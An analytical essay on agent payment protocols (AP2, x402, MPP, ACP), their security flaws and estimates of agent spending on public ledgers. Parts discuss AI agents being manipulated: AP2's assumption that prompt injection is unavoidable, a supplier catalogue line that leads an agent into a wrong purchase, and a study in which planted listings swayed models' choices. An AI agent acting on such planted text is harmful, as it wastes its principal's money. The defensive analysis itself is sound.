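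AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two mandates that divide an agent's authority. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and the company that supplies the means of payment checks it. Each mandate can be open, setting limits for a purchase still to be found, or closed, referring to one particular purchase.

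For the customs order, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The purchasing agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to a manager at the parts maker. The manager approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
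3. The supplier sends the agent a signed offer: 10,000 records for 2,000 dollars.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the offer.
5. The supplier and the payment company compare the closed mandates with the manager's limits, and return signed receipts that accept or reject them.

If the manager is available when the offer arrives, the manager can sign the closed mandates directly, and the open ones are unnecessary.

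The agent's model takes part in most of this, but its output has little authority. AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, which is text planted for an AI agent to read and mistake for an instruction. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. For an agent that reads strangers' offers, AP2's assumption seems safer than Dynamic's.

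The supplier can later show that somebody signed the limits, that the agent's key accepted this offer and that the offer met the limits. It sees only the limits that apply to its sale, so it need not learn which other suppliers the manager had approved. In a dispute, a court could use the fingerprint to match the two mandates and the two receipts, which together record the offer, the price, the payee and each side's answer. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long anybody must keep these documents or how a court obtains them, so the parts maker should store its own copies.

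How much the record proves depends on whose key signed at step 2. AP2 allows the manager to sign with a credential issued by a third party, such as a bank. It also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after showing the manager the screen. In that case the court has the provider's statement that a manager agreed, and the provider may have an interest in the outcome. Neither version shows that the manager had the power to commit the firm. The law of agency and contract determines whether a deal outside the limits still binds the parts maker.

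AP2 also relies on different parties than a smart account does. Every validator on a ledger runs the smart account's rules, whereas in AP2 companies, including the merchant, run the checks. If the supplier is fraudulent, its check of the checkout mandate protects nobody, and the parts maker depends on the payment company's check.

Reuse of open mandates is another weak point. An agent must not use one for two purchases unless it has received a signed rejection of the first purchase, but AP2 leaves enforcing this rule and managing live mandates mostly to the ordinary code around the agent. Payment companies may refuse a second use but don't have to. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

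### A policy for the customs order

Suppose a manager at the parts maker writes a policy that lets the agent pay a specific supplier up to 2,000 dollars within seven days. The first difficulty is that the manager cannot name the supplier in advance, because the firm wanted the agent to find one. Either the agent chooses a supplier and the manager then approves its address, or the manager approves a list of suppliers beforehand and the agent can never hire a new one. Leaving the supplier out of the policy would remove its most useful limit.

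In code, the policy says:

- Contract: USDC, and no other.
- Function: transfer only, with no approvals.
- Payee: the supplier's address.
- Total: 2,000,000,000 millionths of a dollar.
- Time: seven days from signing.

When an agent pays a supplier in USDC, it calls the USDC contract, and the supplier's address appears only in the attached data. A manager could easily mistakenly put the supplier's address in MetaMask's limit on the addresses that the agent may call. To restrict the payee, the policy needs a different MetaMask enforcer, which compares the data at a set position with an expected value. In a USDC transfer, the first four bytes identify the function, and the payee comes next.

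The agent now makes four requests, each under a fresh copy of the policy.

**The right order.** On day three the agent asks to pay the supplier 2,000 dollars. Every check passes and the payment uses up the total spending limit, so repeating it after a lost connection would fail.

If the agent mistakenly adds three zeros to a 2,000 dollar payment, the code rejects the resulting 2,000,000 dollar request because it exceeds the cap. The code would not block the same mistake if the amount stayed under the cap, such as a test payment of 1 dollar that became 1,000.

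The person who writes the policy can also get the units wrong. An example in MetaMask's documentation describes a limit of 10 USDC, but the code beside it sets 10,000 units, or one cent. That error is safe because the payments would fail, but the opposite error would turn a cap of 2,000 dollars into one of 2,000,000. AP2's documentation specifies the maximum payment in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example. It also gives 1000.00 as an example budget limit without stating the unit, so one program could read a budget of 200,000 as 2,000 dollars and another as 200,000 dollars.

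**A payment in small parts.** The agent asks for ten payments of 400 dollars, perhaps because the supplier's agent has asked for more money in installments. If the cap applied to each payment separately, all ten would pass and the supplier would receive 4,000 dollars. A running total stops the sixth:

5 × 400 = 2,000 dollars
6 × 400 = 2,400 dollars

A daily cap of 2,000 dollars would not replace the limit on the running total, since it allows 14,000 dollars in seven days. The limit on the running total also allows legitimate small payments, and the agent could pay 20 cents a record 10,000 times without exceeding it. On a ledger, the enforcer contract keeps the total. Under AP2, whoever checks the budget has to keep track of every earlier payment under the same mandate, and a company that saw only some of them would undercount the spending.

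**An allowed payment for the wrong purpose.** The supplier also sells a list of importers' contact details for 2,000 dollars. A line in its catalogue persuades the agent that the parts maker needs the list, and the agent buys it. The payment is allowed because the payee, token, amount and date are all correct. A USDC transfer has no field for what the money buys, so the transaction could be identical to the right one except for its serial number and fee.

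Code can limit whatever appears in the transaction or in the ledger's records: payee, token, function, amount, running total, number of payments and time. It cannot enforce conditions such as "for the customs records", "at a fair price" or "unless we have already hired somebody else", because they appear in neither.

The firm can express part of a purchase's purpose in a form that code can check. In AP2 the manager can list acceptable items by catalogue number, with a quantity for each. If the mandate specifies 10,000 record classifications, the supplier's check should then reject a contact list. But the supplier writes the catalogue, so a dishonest supplier could sell the contact list under the number for classifications. Even an honest supplier could classify the wrong 10,000 records. AP2 also lets firms define new types of limit, but a checker that does not recognise a limit has to treat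 it as failed. The purchase then stops or goes back to the manager, so a condition such as "experienced with machine parts" is of little use until the other side's software can test it.

A person can judge the purpose of a purchase, and so can a second language model to some extent, although the text that misled the first model may also mislead the second. If that judgment fails, the policy limits the parts maker's loss to 2,000 dollars. But the limits of separate policies add up, so a firm with 50 such policies open in the same week has 100,000 dollars at risk.

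### If somebody could forge signatures

All these arrangements assume that nobody can produce a signature without the key. Ordinary Ethereum accounts sign with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method, and AP2's sample mandates also use elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones could sign as the owner of the parts maker's policy and write a new one.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to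 withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier. They had planned to take several more years.

The statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the signatures on Ethereum accounts are among the weakened methods. Its advice to move to standards based on different mathematics is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft backed the US government's call for organisations to switch as soon as possible.

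New signature methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system used. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing is about as good as it could be, because people are still choosing the replacements for current methods.

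A company can replace the keys on its own systems, but on a public ledger nobody can replace another person's key, and the network accepts only one signature method for an ordinary account. ERC-4337 lets a smart account's code define its signature method, so a firm could switch to a post-quantum method and keep its address, although the new signatures are many times longer and would cost more in fees. The validators' votes also depend on elliptic-curve signatures, and changing those requires an upgrade of the whole network.

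For ordinary accounts that have adopted smart-account code through EIP-7702, the remaining danger is the original key. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) proposes letting such accounts permanently disable that key. The network would then reject anything the key signed, but some token contracts check signatures themselves and would still accept the key until a separate change stopped them. The proposal is still a draft and sets no date.

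Signatures on mandates must stay secure for longer than signatures on payments. A forger cannot undo a payment that is already final. But the parts maker might need to show a court a mandate five years from now, and if anybody could forge such signatures by then, the supplier could argue that the parts maker had forged it. One precaution is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of each mandate on a ledger when the manager signs it, as evidence that the mandate existed before forgery became possible.

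## Paying per request: the x402 protocol and its weak points

The parts maker's agent may now spend up to 2,000 dollars with the supplier. If it pays the whole sum upfront, a dishonest supplier can keep the money and send nothing. If it buys one classified record at a time for 20 cents, it can stop at the first bad one. Cards are a poor way to pay 20 cents because their fixed fee is often higher than that. In May 2025 Coinbase published x402, a protocol that lets a program pay in stablecoin as part of an ordinary web request, without first opening an account with the seller. The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", one of the codes that web servers send with their replies, like 404 for a missing page. The web's designers reserved code 402 in the 1990s, but hardly anybody used it for decades.

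### One record, message by message

Suppose the supplier takes USDC on Base. Buying one classification takes seven steps:

1. **Request.** The agent sends a customs record to the supplier's web server.
2. **Price.** The server replies "402 Payment Required" and lists the ways to pay, from which the caller picks one, as Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* explains. Each entry gives a ledger, a token, an amount, the supplier's address and a time limit.
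3. **Signed authorisation.** The agent's wallet signs a permission to move 20 cents from the firm's account to the supplier's. It contains an expiry time and a random number that the USDC contract will accept only once. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. **Check.** The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks signed payments and submits them to the ledger. The facilitator checks the signature, payee, amount and expiry time, and whether the account holds 20 cents. No money moves yet.
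5. **Work.** The supplier's program classifies the record.
6. **Settlement.** The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract, pays the network fee and reports the result to the server.
7. **Delivery.** The server sends the tariff code with a receipt.

Some servers deliver straight after the check and settle later.

The agent signs an authorisation and the facilitator sends the transaction, so the agent needs no ether. But a wallet that counts only the transactions it sends would miss these payments, so the firm's spending limits have to cover authorisations too.

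Each x402 payment is still a ledger transaction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, counted about 120 million x402 transactions on Base and Solana in 2025, which cost about 202,000 dollars in total fees. That averages 0.17 cents per transaction, or 17 dollars for 10,000 records paid for one at a time. A seller who charges a tenth of a cent per request would take in less than the average fee.

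### Who runs each part

Coinbase, the company behind Base, also runs the largest facilitator. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, put that facilitator's share of x402 activity at about 33 percent in May 2026, ahead of Dexter with 25 and PayAI with 14. Among blockchains, Base had 54 percent, Solana 35 and Polygon 10. Nearly all the money was Circle's USDC. According to Coinbase's *x402 Foundation*, the company finished handing control of the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in April 2026. That foundation had 40 members, including Google, Stripe and Visa.

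The parts maker does not have to trust the facilitator with its money. The signature fixes the payee and the amount, so a dishonest facilitator could delay or refuse a payment but not redirect it. The supplier depends on the facilitator more, because a false report of settlement could lead it to deliver without being paid. The supplier can check payments on the ledger or do without a facilitator, which Cloudflare describes as optional. Yet 93 percent of the servers that Wang and colleagues observed used a single facilitator, so a fault at a large one affects many sellers at once. The parts maker still has to trust the supplier to deliver.

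### Payment and delivery can come apart

A hotel can ask a guest's bank to hold money on a card at arrival and collect it at departure. x402 checks that an agent's account has enough money for a request, but doesn't reserve that money. Suppose an agent with 100 dollars in its account sends 1,000 records at once to be classified at 20 cents each. Every check passes because the account still contains 100 dollars, but the total bill is 200 dollars, so half the settlements fail. A supplier that delivers straight after the check has classified 500 records without being paid.

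The supplier can instead settle the payment before it delivers. If its server then crashes before delivery, the parts maker has paid for a tariff code it never receives, and nobody can reverse the payment. The parts maker can limit this loss to 20 cents by waiting for each answer before it pays again. A supplier that delivers before settling can lose much more because it may be serving many requests at once.

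Wang and colleagues found that 1.99 percent of x402 settlements on Base failed. In most cases the authorisation had already been used or cancelled, or the account didn't have enough money. More than half of the failures came from 57 senders. Excluding their failures, the rate is about 0.9 percent, which would be 90 records, or 18 dollars, on this order.

Slow work adds to the risk because the authorisation can expire before the supplier collects. The 15 facilitators in the same study accept authorisations with as little as three to seven seconds left, which is not enough if the classification takes ten seconds.

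### Five conditions and where they fail

Ling and colleagues defined five invariants, or conditions that every x402 payment should meet. They traced each failure to one of three layers: the protocol's specification, the software development kits (SDKs, ready-made code that sellers build on), or the way a seller deploys that code.

| Invariant | What it requires | Layer where it failed |
|---|---|---|
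| Payment integrity | Every delivery has a confirmed payment from this buyer to this seller | Deployment, and one SDK |
| Value consistency | The payment covers the price | Protocol and deployment |
| Context binding | An authorisation is good for one particular item | Protocol |
| Authorization uniqueness | One authorisation buys one delivery | SDK |
| Execution conservation | Costly work starts only once the money is settled or locked | Protocol and deployment |

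Context binding fails because the signed authorisation gives the payer, payee, amount and time but not the item. In all 100 trials, an authorisation for one item also gave access to another at the same price. The seller still gets its money, but a buyer could get past a stock limit or into a restricted service. None of Coinbase's four official SDKs checked the item soundly. A seller can protect itself by using a different receiving address for each item, because the signature covers the payee.

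Authorisation uniqueness fails when the web server does not record which authorisations it has seen. The USDC contract accepts each one only once, but the server can still deliver twice. Ling and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests through Coinbase's facilitator, and their own test shop delivered twice for one payment in 6 percent of the rounds. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, got a far worse result from a live service on a test network, where 1,000 copies of one payment produced 248 deliveries and one settlement.

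Some sellers, such as AI services that charge by the length of the answer, cannot know the price in advance. For these cases, x402 lets the buyer sign a maximum and the seller collect the actual cost afterwards. Ling and colleagues tested this on a service from the company Thirdweb with a maximum of one cent. Fifty simultaneous requests all passed the check and produced 4.7 cents' worth of output, but the service collected only a tenth of a cent. In another test, the standard settings limited settlements to ten a second but did not slow deliveries to match, so 50 requests got answers and only five were paid for.

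Better code would not solve a further pricing problem. A language model may do a lot of hidden reasoning before it writes a short answer, and the seller pays for all of it. Suppose the same visible tariff code costs the supplier 10 cents to produce for an easy record and 90 cents for a hard one. At 20 cents, the buyer of an easy record pays twice its cost, while a hard record costs the supplier 4.5 times the price:

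2 × 4.5 = 9

The fairest price is 30 cents, where both ratios equal 3. The two ratios multiply to 90 ÷ 10 = 9 at any price, so the larger is never below 3, the square root of 9. Ling and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any price based only on the visible answer. The supplier can avoid the limit by also charging for hidden reasoning, but then the buyer has to trust the supplier's count.

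Caching can also let clients get paid responses without paying. Many sites store copies of their responses to avoid generating them again. Li and colleagues put a common caching program in front of a paid service, and all 1,000 unpaid requests received the stored response. When the service marked its responses as not to be stored, none of the unpaid requests received one.

Their estimate of losses from replaced blocks deserves less weight. They calculated that a seller who delivers before a payment is final would lose up to 5.18 percent of payments, but this assumes a 5 percent chance that the ledger drops the payment, which almost never happens on Base.

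### Paid but denied

Anyone who sees an ordinary USDC authorisation can submit it, including a company that handles the web traffic between buyer and seller. On a test network, Li and colleagues had an unrelated account submit a buyer's authorisation before the facilitator did. The money left the buyer's account, but the facilitator's attempt failed because the contract had already accepted that authorisation, and the server refused to deliver and demanded payment.

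The money still went to the seller, since the signature fixes the payee. An honest seller could therefore have found the payment on the ledger and delivered. The buyer's software also needs to check the ledger, because an agent that mistakes the second payment request for a new bill will pay twice.

An agent can also lose money by choosing a bad seller. Li and colleagues simulated a directory of x402 services and added one listing with a carefully written description to each of 12 categories. Three language models chose the added listing in about 70 percent of their decisions. The parts maker's agent found its supplier online, so it faces this risk before it signs anything.

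### Fixes and responses

Sellers can apply several of the remedies themselves. They can record each authorisation before starting work, refuse to accept it twice, settle before delivering, and mark paid replies as not for storage. For services with variable prices, Ling and colleagues built a version that collects payment in installments as the answer is written, which limits the loss from an interrupted request to a tenth of a cent. None of 500 attempted attacks on it succeeded, and it added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. The tests did not cover item swapping, which a seller's settings cannot fully prevent.

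Both teams want the signature to cover the item, and Li and colleagues also want it to fix which facilitator may submit the payment. USDC's contract sets the format of the authorisation, so x402's developers cannot add a field. They could instead replace the random number with a cryptographic hash of the request and a value unique to that request, so that the seller could check that the authorisation matched the item.

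Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues also reported theirs to Coinbase. Neither paper describes a reply, but in March 2026 the x402 project adopted a partial fix for duplicate deliveries that keeps a record of each in-progress Solana payment for 120 seconds.

Wang and colleagues found that all 15 facilitators they studied broke at least one of their eight security rules. Fourteen did not reject payments that were worthless or could not settle, which leaves the operator paying network fees for nothing. One of the busiest did not check instructions attached to certain smart-account signatures, and a stranger could have used them to take the facilitator's own funds. The researchers alerted 14 of the operators in January 2026. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six flaws and fixed some of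 them.

### Sessions: many purchases, few transactions

Stripe, a payments company, and Tempo, which built a payments ledger, published the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in 2026. Like x402, it starts from the 402 reply. It can handle single payments, and it offers sessions for repeated purchases from one seller. In a session, the buyer sets money aside in advance, and each purchase adds to a running total that is paid from it.

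The parts maker's agent would deposit 2,000 dollars in a smart contract. For each record, the agent signs a voucher for the running total: 20 cents, then 40, then 60. The supplier checks each signature itself and keeps the newest voucher. If the agent stops after 3,000 records, the supplier submits the last voucher, for 600 dollars, and the contract returns the other 1,400 to the agent. The ledger handles a few transactions instead of 3,000.

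Unlike x402's single payments, the deposit locks the agent's money so that the agent cannot spend it elsewhere. Copying a voucher gains nothing because each voucher states a running total, not an extra payment. However, the deposit stays locked until the session closes, and a thief with the agent's key could sign vouchers for all of it. Either the agent must still send a 20-cent voucher before getting the record, or the supplier must send the record before getting the voucher.

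### Tying payment to the work

Sessions are a form of payment channel, in which two parties lock money on a ledger and settle only the final balance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *A402* that such a channel tracks balances but records nothing about the work. Their design adds secure hardware, which can run a program without interference from the hardware's owner and sign evidence of which program ran.

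For each record, a service acting for the buyer locks 20 cents in the channel. The supplier's hardware classifies the record, encrypts the answer with a secret number, and returns it with an unfinished signature on the payment. The buyer's service checks that signature and approves the payment. To collect, the supplier must finish the signature, which reveals the secret number.

In the simplest version, the finished signature is the unfinished one plus the secret. With toy numbers, if the unfinished signature is 41 and the finished one is 58, the buyer's service subtracts:

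58 − 41 = 17

It then uses 17 to decrypt the tariff code. If the supplier never collects, the buyer gets no answer but keeps its money.

In tests the system handled up to 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds, and the number of ledger transactions did not grow with the number of requests. But the supplier has to run its service on suitable hardware, and both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The design does not cover attacks that extract secrets from the hardware indirectly, for example by timing it. The hardware proves only that the agreed program ran, so if the parts maker accepts a program that labels every record as bicycles, the supplier gets paid for 10,000 bicycles even if the labels are wrong.

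### How the checkout protocol differs

OpenAI and Stripe published the similarly named Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, but it is for shopping through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The shopper confirms an order in the chat, and the chatbot gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop charges the token through its usual payment company and remains responsible for delivery and returns.

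| | x402 single payments | MPP session | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical purchase | One request to a web service | Many requests to the same service | Goods from a shop |
| Who approves | The agent's wallet, for each payment | The agent's wallet, for the deposit and each voucher | The shopper, for each order |
| Ledger transactions for 10,000 records | 10,000 | A few | None, if the buyer pays by card |
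| If nothing arrives | The buyer depends on the seller for a refund | The agent stops signing vouchers | The buyer can ask for a refund or dispute the card charge |

Neither an x402 authorisation nor an MPP voucher shows what a manager at the parts maker approved, so the firm would still need something like AP2's mandates. If the firm wants the whole file at once and a way to get its money back, a card payment suits it better than x402, provided the supplier takes cards.

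## How much agents use ledgers, and whether they need them

Nobody keeps a register of software agents, so researchers use payments on public ledgers to estimate what agents spend. Most of them study x402, because its payments are fairly easy to identify. Their monthly figures for 2026 range from about 5,000 dollars, for payments that agents probably made, to 2.6 billion dollars, for all transfers made with the kind of signed authorisation x402 uses.

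### What the counts include

The highest transaction counts include every payment made through the protocol. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. The median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90 percent of the active wallets examined received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón reads the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work rather than one-off trials. But someone running a set of wallets with a script could also produce regular deposits and immediate spending.

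Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced where the money in x402 payments came from and where it went next, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted a payment as x402 if the USDC contract had recorded a signed authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. This gave 136.7 million settlements on Base worth 44.1 million dollars, an average of 32 cents. They then grouped accounts, mainly by which account had first funded them, and sorted the settlements by what they could prove from the ledger.

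| Group | What the ledger shows | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An account paid itself, or the money never left a closed cluster | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and seller belong to one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The seller is outside the payer's cluster | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three accounts made nearly all the self-payments, 27 million of them in November 2025, and stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal cluster, one funder spread money over 337 wallets, which sent 31.6 million payments to a single account. That account received $415,765 and returned $408,848 to the funder. The cluster's payments made up 23 percent of all x402 settlements on Base, at a net cost of about $6,900.

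Operators have a reason to do this. Public rankings sort x402 services by number of transactions, and some projects sell tokens whose appeal depends on the project looking busy. It also cost operators almost nothing, because the facilitators paid the network fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million settlements. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator started charging for each settlement, and the daily count began its largest sustained fall. Some of the big wallet fleets were shutting down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain all of the fall.

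An internal payment can reflect real trade. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account and collect their payments in another, with the customers paying the company another way. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for independent trade, from 187,861 dollars to 20.3 million dollars. The upper figure covers all payments that were not provably fictitious. The lower figure covers only payments from outside any linked cluster to services in Coinbase's public catalogue, so it omits unlisted services, and it may include some payers whose link to the seller the researchers did not find.

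Other filters give different totals. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditor, cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock that attributed 73 million dollars in 176 million transactions to agents between May 2025 and April 2026. Visa, working with the data company Artemis, removed suspected sham trades and tests from x402's record for almost the same months and was left with 15.0 million dollars in 109.6 million transactions. For a single 30-day period, Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compares 24 million dollars according to x402's own site with 3 million according to ledger data and 1.6 million after an Artemis analyst removed the sham trades.

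The figure of 2.6 billion dollars comes from *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) by Bitquery, a data company. Bitquery counted every USDC payment made by signed authorisation on five ledgers in August, including many that had nothing to do with x402. A single contract that moves USDC between ledgers accounted for 88 percent of the money. Tiny payments, which Bitquery attributes to agents, made up 71 percent of the 18.3 million transactions. Bitquery values them at about 57,000 dollars in total, which is probably too low, because one loop of 5.7 million one-cent payments on the Polygon ledger alone adds up to 57,000 dollars. That loop and a second repeating flow involving one wallet on Base made up 83 percent of the tiny payments. The other 2.2 million or so came from thousands of buyers and sellers.

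Some of that trade is real. Levine names Firecrawl, which fetches web pages for one cent a query, and StableEnrich, which sells business contacts to sales teams' agents for pennies. But the median seller on Base took in only $2.50 in August, according to Bitquery, and fewer than 6 percent of July's sellers sold anything in August. Roughly three quarters of the 1,300 or so sellers that had at least ten payments in July were still selling a month later.

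### Why a ledger cannot show whether the payer is an agent

An x402 payment leaves a record of the payer's account, the seller's account, the amount, the time and the facilitator that submitted it. The record doesn't show whether the payer was a language model that chose the service or a script that runs every night, because both sign the same kind of authorisation.

The usual signs of sham trading don't help either. Investigators of exchanges look for round-the-clock activity, identical amounts and many accounts with one source of funds. But a genuine agent may work all night, pay a fixed tenth of a cent per request, and draw on a wallet that its provider funds along with thousands of others. The final destination of the money is better evidence, so Ling and colleagues based their groups on it.

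They also looked at what time of day accounts made payments. Among accounts with at least 50 payments, those that paid for publicly listed services concentrated their payments in certain hours, while accounts in the fictitious group paid at an almost constant rate. People therefore probably triggered many of the payments to listed services, for instance by giving an assistant a task during the working day. The method cannot distinguish a sham account from a real agent that works around the clock.

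Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, tried to isolate the agents for the analytics firm TRM Labs. Known facilitators had settled 52.7 million dollars in 198.9 million transactions on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge removed accounts that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left 25.6 million dollars of likely commerce, to which Hodge applied two tests:

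- The permissive test accepts a payer if a facilitator submitted its payments, the average was below a dollar, and the amounts varied.
- The strict test also requires that the pattern lasted for months, and that the payer either appears in a public register of agents or bought from more than one seller.

Over 16 months, agents accounted for about $1.9 million of the commerce (7.5 percent) under the permissive test and about $150,000 (0.6 percent) under the strict one.

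Both tests would mistake the parts maker's agent for a script if it bought its 10,000 customs classifications one at a time. It would pay the same seller 20 cents each time, and both tests count a payer whose price never varies as a script. Hodge concedes that many of today's agents may work this way. The permissive test can also mistake a script for an agent, since a simple script passes it by buying from a service with variable prices.

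The estimates therefore disagree partly because they define agents differently. Bitquery counts any software that pays without a person's approval and reports a share of transactions, while Hodge looks for software that seems to make its own choices and reports a share of dollars. The data company Dune goes further and, with "high" confidence, labels every such settlement as commerce between businesses. According to figures from Ling and colleagues, 85 percent of the settlements on Base stayed within a single cluster of accounts.

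Sellers could provide the missing evidence. The supplier knows whether it classified a record for each 20-cent payment, and a signed statement that it did would distinguish its sales from circular payments. The statement still wouldn't show whether the buyer was a language model or a script.

### The argument that agents need ledgers

Low usage so far doesn't refute the claim that agents will need ledgers. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that agents should run on public ledgers because these solve three problems. Agents have no legal identity, so they cannot open bank accounts. Their payments are too small for card fees. They also deal with strangers they cannot sue, so they need a way to settle that doesn't require trusting anyone.

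**Accounts.** The parts maker's agent has no identity documents to show a bank, but it can spend from the company's account. EMARKETER reports that Citi and US Bank already let customers link their cards to AI agents through Mastercard. Xu wants agents to be independent of people, and regards an agent that relies on a human's account as merely a tool. This supports giving agents their own money only if independence is the goal. A firm buying customs classifications wants a tool, and its supplier would rather have a customer it can identify and locate.

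The point about accounts is stronger for sellers. According to Xu, a business needs legal registration and a tax number to accept cards. A student who has written a customs classifier can receive USDC the same afternoon. Buyers also benefit, because an agent with a wallet can try a new service once without signing up. Three of the sellers that Levine names, including Firecrawl, also take cards, so by using the ledger their customers avoid only a registration form and perhaps a subscription.

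**Fees.** Xu gives the usual card fee as 30 cents plus a percentage. A common rate for online sales in the US is 2.9 percent. For Base, the census gives an average network fee of

355,583 dollars ÷ 136.7 million settlements = 0.26 cents

and Bitquery's August figures imply about half that. Suppose also that the parts maker's bank charges 50 cents for a transfer. The three methods then compare as follows.

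| Purchase | Card | USDC on Base | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for 1 cent | 30 cents, or 30 times the price | 0.26 cents, or 26% | 50 cents, or 50 times the price |
| An order for 40 dollars | 1.46 dollars, or 3.7% | 0.26 cents, or less than 0.01% | 50 cents, or 1.3% |
| The customs order for 2,000 dollars | 58.30 dollars, or 2.9% | 0.26 cents | 50 cents, or 0.03% |

A seller can't charge for a single one-cent call by card but can through a ledger, although the fee takes a quarter of the price. The ledger is also cheapest in the other two rows, before counting the cost of converting dollars to USDC and back. If the two conversions together cost half a percent, they add 20 cents to the 40-dollar order and 10 dollars to the 2,000-dollar order. A bank transfer is then the cheapest way to pay for the customs order.

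The card fee also buys the right to dispute the charge. The supplier pays the 58.30 dollars and probably adds it to its price, so the buyer in effect pays 2.9 percent for insurance. If disputes always succeeded, the insurance would be worth buying whenever more than about one in 34 unknown suppliers took the money and delivered nothing. Protection on a ledger also costs money. Bitquery found a checkout contract on Base that holds the buyer's payment before releasing it, and the main company processing payments through it charges 1 percent, or 20 dollars on this order.

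Small charges don't have to travel one at a time, either. Suppose a seller of one-cent calls is willing to lose 5 percent to card fees. It has to collect an amount *x* for which

0.30 + 0.029*x* = 0.05*x*

*x* = 14.29 dollars

So the seller needs to bill 1,429 calls together. An agent that makes thousands of calls to the same service reaches that number within a day, and telephone companies have long billed this way. Batching requires one side to extend credit. If the buyer prepays 15 dollars, the seller may disappear with the unused balance, and if the seller bills at the end of the month, the buyer may never pay. A risk of 15 dollars matters little between firms that know each other, but it matters to a seller with thousands of anonymous customers, or to an agent that makes three calls to each of 500 services and never returns.

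The case for one payment per call therefore applies to strangers who trade rarely, and even they have alternatives. Sessions under the Machine Payments Protocol batch the calls without either side extending much credit. The protocol isn't tied to ledgers, since sellers can also take cards through Stripe, according to *Dune Digest 051* (Armani, 2026). A marketplace could also sell access to 500 services and charge the parts maker's card once a month. The agent would then need one account instead of 500, but the marketplace would decide who could sell.

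Payment sizes partly support the argument about fees. In Keyrock's data, as OpenZeppelin reports them, 76 percent of transactions were below 30 cents, the fixed part of a card fee. But payments above one dollar made up 95 percent of the value sent through x402, according to Chainalysis figures in crypto.news, and the card fees on many of those would have been affordable.

**Middlemen.** In Xu's example, one agent hires another to do a computation. The buyer's money sits in a smart contract that pays out when it receives proof that the work is complete, so neither side has to trust the other. Whether code can judge the work is a separate difficulty. The payment still depends on several companies. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the money sent through x402 was in USDC, so almost every buyer and seller relies on Circle, which issues USDC and can freeze it. The BIS, which central banks own,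 lists other weaknesses of stablecoins, including that they sometimes trade above or below the value of the currency they represent.

Payments on Base also depend on Coinbase, and few companies submit them. In the census by Ling and colleagues, one facilitator handled 64 percent of x402 settlements on Base. In August, 20 accounts submitted nine out of ten of the payments Bitquery counted there, and the same wallet had funded all 20 in identical instalments. A ledger does remove the middleman who has to approve each party before the first payment, which matters a good deal for two programs with no prior dealings. Xu calls such settlement "trustless", but that overstates the benefit, because the parties still depend on Coinbase and the few companies that submit payments.

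Xu is right that nobody can sue an agent, but the supplier can sue the parts maker if it can find out who that is. A card company or bank already knows the parts maker's identity, but on a public ledger somebody has to establish it separately.

### Cards and banks adapt

The argument for ledgers also assumed that older systems would not change. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for payments between software programs, some of them for fractions of a cent. Firms set spending limits, which Mastercard enforces, and payments are made by card, from an account or in stablecoin. More than 30 companies support the service, including Coinbase, Stripe and Cloudflare. The announcement gives neither prices nor volumes, so it doesn't show that a card network can carry a one-cent payment more cheaply than Base. Because the service can settle in stablecoin, Mastercard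 may become another intermediary between buyers and sellers on a ledger.

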